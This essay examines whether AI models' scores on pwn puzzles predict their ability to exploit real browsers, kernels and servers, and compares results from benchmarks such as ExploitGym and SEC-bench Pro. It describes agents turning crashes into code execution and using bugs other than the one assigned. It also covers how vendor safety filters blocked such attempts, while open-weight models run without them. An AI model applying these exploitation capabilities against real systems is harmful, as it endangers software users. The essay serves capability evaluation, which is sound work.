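A high score on fresh pwn challenges shows that a model can exploit small programs with planted bugs. Anyone who takes it as evidence that the model can also exploit the browsers, kernels and servers people use is relying on five assumptions:

1. The model did the work itself.
2. Bugs in real software yield the same primitives as bugs in puzzles.
3. A larger program, and having to find the bug in it, doesn't change the task much.
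4. The puzzles had the defenses that deployed software has.
5. The test conditions resembled those of a real attack.

### Whose work the score measures

Tests with fresh challenges, random flags and careful log review meet the first assumption fairly well, at least in ruling out recalled or looked-up answers. Human help is harder to rule out, because players can step in during a live contest and a benchmark's harness may contain an expert's advice.

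DoGNAVY-Exploit, the multi-agent harness from November, includes guidance from security experts for each stage of an exploit. Wang and colleagues ran it with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 40 real bugs, then removed one component at a time. The full harness exploited 30 bugs. It exploited 28 without the shared memory, 24 without the expert guidance, 24 without separate stages and 18 without parallel agents. With only 40 bugs, the drop of six without the guidance could be partly chance. But removing the guidance also raised token use by 86%, which suggests that the agents wasted more effort.

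A result that depends on expert guidance in the harness is just as worrying, because an attacker can use such a harness too. But anyone running the same model in a plain harness should expect weaker results.

### From a real crash to code execution

Exploits of real software often go through the same stages as a pwn solution. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, describes a run in which GPT-5.4 received an input that crashed a debugging build of V8 but caused only a harmless error on the ordinary build. The agent worked out which wrong assumption the engine had made and used it to get a small out-of-bounds read, then the ability to read any address. It then located the C library, redirected execution and obtained the flag. The bug report dates from after the model's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have seen a solution.

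Organisers make sure that a puzzle's bug leads to a flag, but a bug in real software may never allow more than a crash. Training doesn't easily close this gap. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes open models fine-tuned on exploit development. The models began to build primitives for particular targets, but still failed to gain general primitives outside the sandbox or full control.

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, measures how often agents can turn a real crash into code execution. It contains 898 patched vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary (userspace) programs from 161 projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most of the userspace bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds altered inputs to open-source programs until they crash.

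For each bug, the agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has one two-hour attempt, with the main defenses switched off. The flag is on a separate target, where the agent can read it only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second agent reads the log to judge whether the exploit used the intended bug.

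The table shows how many intended bugs each model exploited, followed by how many flags it captured in total. Each model ran in a coding harness such as Claude Code or Codex CLI.

| Model | Userspace (520) | V8 (185) | Kernel (193) | Intended bugs (898) | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 210 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 65 |
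| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the intended bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4%. Mythos Preview did about equally well on userspace and V8, exploiting 20.6% and 20.5% of the bugs, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on V8. The researchers describe V8 as substantially harder than userspace, but that impression comes largely from the larger number of userspace tasks. Both models did worse on the kernel, where Mythos Preview exploited 6% of the bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 11%.

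More than a third of the captured flags came from a bug other than the assigned one. In most of these cases, the agent noticed a more useful bug nearby while studying the assigned one. In a few, it decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable and searched the program for another. Some targets are old versions with other known bugs, so the agents may have remembered some of the bugs they used instead of finding them.

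The intended-bug count is the better measure of whether a model can exploit a given vulnerability. The flag count is closer to what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker usually doesn't care which bug works. The choice of measure affects the comparison between models. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on intended bugs but by only 8% on flags.

The judging introduces a small error. When experts checked 58 logs, GPT-5.5 as judge agreed with them every time, while Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used a bug other than the intended one. Only a Claude judge reviewed the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. At Opus 4.6's error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should have been counted as unintended flags.

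Scores have risen quickly since May. Later results use 869 tasks and allow up to six hours for each. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 293 bugs (33.7%) and Claude Mythos 5 exploited 247 (28.4%), according to figures Wang and colleagues collected for their DoGNAVY-Exploit paper. In September, OpenAI reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra's score also shows that at least about 42% of the bugs are exploitable with defenses off, so unexploitable bugs can't explain most of the low scores in May. Even if none of the other bugs are exploitable, Mythos Preview succeeded on only about 41% of the exploitable ones.

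Open-weight models have improved too. In Claude Code, GLM-5.3 exploited 130 of the 869 bugs. With DoGNAVY-Exploit it exploited 157, the same number as Mythos Preview in May, although the team tried only 485 bugs, which its own experts had selected. The older GLM-5.2 exploited 20 of 27 selected kernel bugs with DoGNAVY-Exploit, compared with Mythos Preview's 12 of 193. Kernel exploits are clearly no longer limited to the best closed models, although GLM-5.2 isn't necessarily stronger than Mythos Preview, since DoGNAVY-Exploit had eight hours per bug.

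### Finding the bug in a large program

ExploitGym gives the agent a crashing input, so it doesn't test whether the agent could have found the bug. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for that ability on V8, Firefox's SpiderMonkey and the Linux kernel, each with millions of lines of code. The agent receives the relevant source directories, the type of vulnerability and the type of error to expect. It has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the bug and may not use automated tools that try random inputs.

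| Target | Bugs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 103 | 49 | 36 | 23 | 2 |
| SpiderMonkey | 104 | 46 | 26 | 29 | 6 |
| Linux kernel | 137 | 106 | 72 | 54 | 5 |
| **Total** | 344 | 201 (58%) | 134 (39%) | 106 (31%) | 13 (4%) |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the kernel was easier because a program can reach its bugs through a fixed set of system calls. In a browser engine, a script has to indirectly steer the compiler and memory manager into the right state.

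GPT-5.5 found and triggered 77% of these kernel bugs but exploited only 11% of the kernel bugs in ExploitGym, where it already had the crashing input. The two sets contain different bugs, but both draw on kernelCTF and on syzbot, Google's automated system for finding kernel crashes. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 had more trouble exploiting kernel bugs than finding them. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar pattern. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reports that the model scored 96.7% on an internal CTF set, 71.2% on SEC-bench Pro and 33.7% on ExploitGym.

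SEC-bench Pro still makes finding bugs easier than it is in practice, because the agent knows which directories contain a bug and what type of bug it is. But the agents could also find bugs that weren't already known. While building and running the benchmark, the researchers came across two such vulnerabilities in V8, including a sandbox escape for which Google paid $20,000.

### When the code is large and unfamiliar

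Macaulay and colleagues argue in their study of live contests that building a challenge around a large application helps AI solvers, because a model scans code far faster than a person can read it. They also write that removing the source code or function names has little effect on AI solvers. They don't report measurements for either claim.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that partly contradict them. Its benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests reverse engineering, the work of understanding a program without its source code. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs averaging about 16,900 lines. Because the programs are private, no model could have seen them in training. Compiling these programs in different ways, and protecting some against analysis, produced 262 test binaries with six tasks each.

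To separate the effects of size and familiarity, the researchers gave two models the same compression task with three different programs. Each program came in eight versions:

| Program | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost (Sol / GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 / $1.60 |
| Public gzip code with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 / $2.78 |
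| New code at realistic scale | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $31.45 / $24.37 |

The models easily handled small unfamiliar code and widely published code, and had trouble only when the code was both large and unfamiliar. But the large program also has a more intricate design, with several compression methods and layers that depend on one another, so some of the added difficulty may come from its design rather than its length.

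These results can be consistent with what Macaulay and colleagues saw. Organisers who want a large target often use real software such as a browser, and models may have read its source code in training. Macaulay and colleagues also compared models with people, whereas SRE-Bench has no human scores. A large codebase can slow an agent down but slow a person down more.

Humans and models have been compared directly only on small programs. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within a point of the best human, or higher, on two compact reverse engineering challenges. Six other agents were much less consistent. The paper also reports that, among 4,000 real programs it decompiled, the share too large for a million-token context window ranged from 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the group. An agent can examine such a program in parts, but then it has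 to decide which parts matter.

Whether the claim about missing function names holds depends on the model. In SRE-Bench, removing the names cut the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71% and three stronger models' scores by 10% to 15%, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's score. Deliberate protection against analysis had a larger effect. It lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 of the six tasks and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to about 0.3, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by 0.1. Macaulay and colleagues were wrong about strong protection for most 2026 models, but nearly right for the best one. Many of the protections in SRE-Bench are new and more elaborate than those in ordinary contests.

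Program size seems to be a much smaller obstacle for the newest models. On SRE-Bench, with public safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six tasks on 31.5% of the binaries that produced a gradable result. Without safeguards or a budget limit, GPT-6 Astra did so in 88.0% of single attempts and solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once in four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% and 98.1%. But SRE-Bench doesn't include exploitation, and many real systems are a hundred times larger than its programs.

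### What happened with the defenses on

Many pwn challenges use NX, stack canaries, ASLR and PIE, so solving them is practice against defenses that real programs use. Deployed software often adds other defenses, such as the V8 sandbox or restrictions on what an ordinary user can ask the kernel to do.

ExploitGym has separate switches for several defenses. For userspace programs, one switch controls canaries and another controls ASLR and PIE together. V8 tasks have switches for ASLR and the V8 sandbox. Kernel tasks have one for KASLR and one for whether ordinary users can create user namespaces, which expose more kernel code to attack. Wang and colleagues report results only with each domain's defenses on together, so their figures can't show how many exploits any single defense stopped.

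They re-ran every task that a model had solved. The table gives the number of exploits before and after they turned the defenses on:

| Model | Userspace | V8 | Kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Other four models together | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

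Across all the models, 15% of the userspace exploits still worked against the defenses in this test, compared with 23% for V8 and 33% for the kernel. Kernel bugs were the hardest to exploit, but the defenses stopped the smallest share of kernel exploits. This is likely in part because KASLR is weak, and agents got around it by using side-channel leaks or by changing kernel data they could reach without finding a randomized address.

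The defenses probably account for less of the drop than the table suggests, because some solves would not have repeated anyway. Suppose Mythos Preview would have repeated 70% of its solves with the defenses still off. Its total would have fallen from 157 to 110 by chance alone, and the defenses would account only for the further drop to 45. The researchers also didn't retry the tasks a model had failed the first time, so a few more exploits might have worked with the defenses on. Re-running the same tasks with the defenses off would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

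GPT-5.4's V8 exploit shows the effect more clearly, because the researchers could see which steps stopped working. The agent's primitives were enough to gain control of the engine with its defenses off. With the defenses back on, ASLR prevented the agent from working out addresses reliably, and the sandboxes blocked the forged objects it had used to gain control.

Newer models have weakened this objection considerably. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution on all 41 ExploitBench bugs with V8's normal defenses on, and the agents in *Aftershock* built 17 Android exploits despite many production defenses. But four models had totals of zero in ExploitGym, which shows that a pwn score from a test without comparable defenses is still poor evidence that a model can exploit defended software.

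### Test conditions and real attacks

A test can make exploitation easier than it is in practice. In ExploitGym, the agent has the exact program the target runs and its startup settings, and it can reset the target after a crash. Nobody watches for failed attempts. A real attacker may have to guess the software version, and a crash may alert the defender.

Other conditions make the test harder than a real attack. Each agent had one attempt at an assigned bug, without web search or the usual specialist exploitation tools. An attacker can spend weeks on a target, rehearse on a private copy, look up published exploits and abandon a bug they can't exploit.

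Safeguards also affect scores. The main ExploitGym runs used special research access with the companies' filters off. When the researchers restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits. The filters blocked 88.2% of its attempts before the agent used any tool, and the rest never got past gathering information. An ordinary customer therefore couldn't have reproduced its 120 exploits by giving the model the same instructions. Open-weight models can run without such filters.

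Irregular has tested the same models on both puzzles and real targets. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware without planted bugs, and many tasks require the model to find a vulnerability as well as exploit it. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 85% on Irregular's short exploitation puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. Their success rates on FrontierCyber were much lower:

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
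|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The model with a perfect average on the puzzles still failed on most of the medium and hard real targets. The puzzle score also hid much of the improvement between the two models, because it could rise by only 15 percentage points, while success on hard real targets more than doubled.

### Claude Opus 4.6 from puzzle to browser

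Claude Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench. With so little pwn in Cybench, this tells us little about its skill at binary exploitation. Four other tests come closer:

| Test | What the model had to do | Harness and limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricerca pwn challenges | Find a bug in a contest program and capture the flag | Claude Code, up to three attempts of one hour | 11 of 28 (39%) |
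| SEC-bench Pro | Find and trigger a bug in a browser engine or the kernel | Claude Code, 90 minutes | 106 of 344 (31%) |
| ExploitGym | Turn a supplied crash into code execution, with defenses off | Claude Code, one attempt of two hours | 15 of 898 (1.7%) |
| ExploitBench | Use a patch to achieve code execution in V8, with defenses on | The benchmark's own harness, three attempts of 300 turns | 0 of 41 |

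The extra attempts in the Ricerca study explain only part of the difference from ExploitGym. Even if Opus 4.6 had used all three attempts on every challenge and succeeded only once on each of the 11 it solved, its success rate per attempt would have been 13%. That is almost eight times its ExploitGym rate, even though Ricerca's agents also had to find the bug.

Some of the remaining gap comes from real bugs that nobody can exploit. At least about 42% of the ExploitGym bugs are exploitable, so Opus 4.6 succeeded on at most about 4% of the exploitable ones. Even after this correction, its success rate per attempt was at least three times higher on the puzzles. A longer time limit would probably not have helped, because the model stalled early in its six-hour runs.

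Time was a bigger problem for Opus 4.6 in SEC-bench Pro, where it reached the 90-minute limit on 208 of the 344 bugs. Lee and colleagues point out that it solved 91% of the kernel tasks it finished, but this overstates how well it would have done with a longer limit. An agent can stop early once it finds the bug, but tends to keep working until time runs out if it doesn't.

On ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues report that models began to make progress on primitives inside the V8 sandbox with Opus 4.6, but only Mythos Preview achieved code execution in the benchmark's own harness. Together, the four tests show that a model can have a near-perfect CTF score and a respectable result on fresh pwn challenges, yet almost no ability to exploit hardened software. Because the tests differ in several ways at once, they don't show how much each difference lowered the score.

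Mythos Preview's results show that Opus 4.6's low scores didn't reflect a fixed limit on what language models can do with real software. The two models scored nearly the same on Cybench, where Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks Anthropic gave it. On ExploitGym, with the same harness and time limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 bugs and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions, which may have helped but probably doesn't account for a tenfold difference. With the defenses on, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits still worked, and none of Opus 4.6's did.

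CTF scores can rank models in the wrong order. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's capture-the-flag tasks, although Mythos Preview exploited more bugs in ExploitGym. Epoch AI explains that scores on many early benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Some early comparisons also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview, so the puzzles may not be the only reason for the reversed order.

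### Whether a low score is reassuring

A model that can't exploit a short program with a planted bug seems unlikely to do better against a browser. Opus 4.6, for example, solved none of the three JavaScript engine challenges in the Ricerca study, and it exploited only two of the 185 V8 bugs in ExploitGym, even with defenses off. Its puzzle score was a good guide to its low success rate on V8, but didn't mean that it couldn't exploit a real engine at all.

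A low score is less informative about a model's skill if the model refused tasks, as Claude Fable 5 did on Cybench, or stopped early, as Opus 4.7 did in ExploitGym. Different instructions or a version without safeguards could change such scores considerably without making the model more skilled.

A model's score can also understate its ability because of the harness. GLM-5.2 exploited 39 ExploitGym bugs in Claude Code and 79 with DoGNAVY-Exploit, even though the team tried only 225 of the 869 bugs with the second harness. A developer who tested GLM-5.2 only in Claude Code would have missed at least half of the bugs that an attacker could exploit with the same downloaded model.

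Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who has many targets. Opus 4.6 cost an average of $21.76 per ExploitGym task, or about $1,300 for each of its 15 exploits. Its success rate was 1.7%, so an attacker who used it on 100 similar bugs would have an 81% chance of exploiting at least one. That calculation applies only to targets with their defenses off, since none of the 15 exploits worked after the researchers turned the defenses on.
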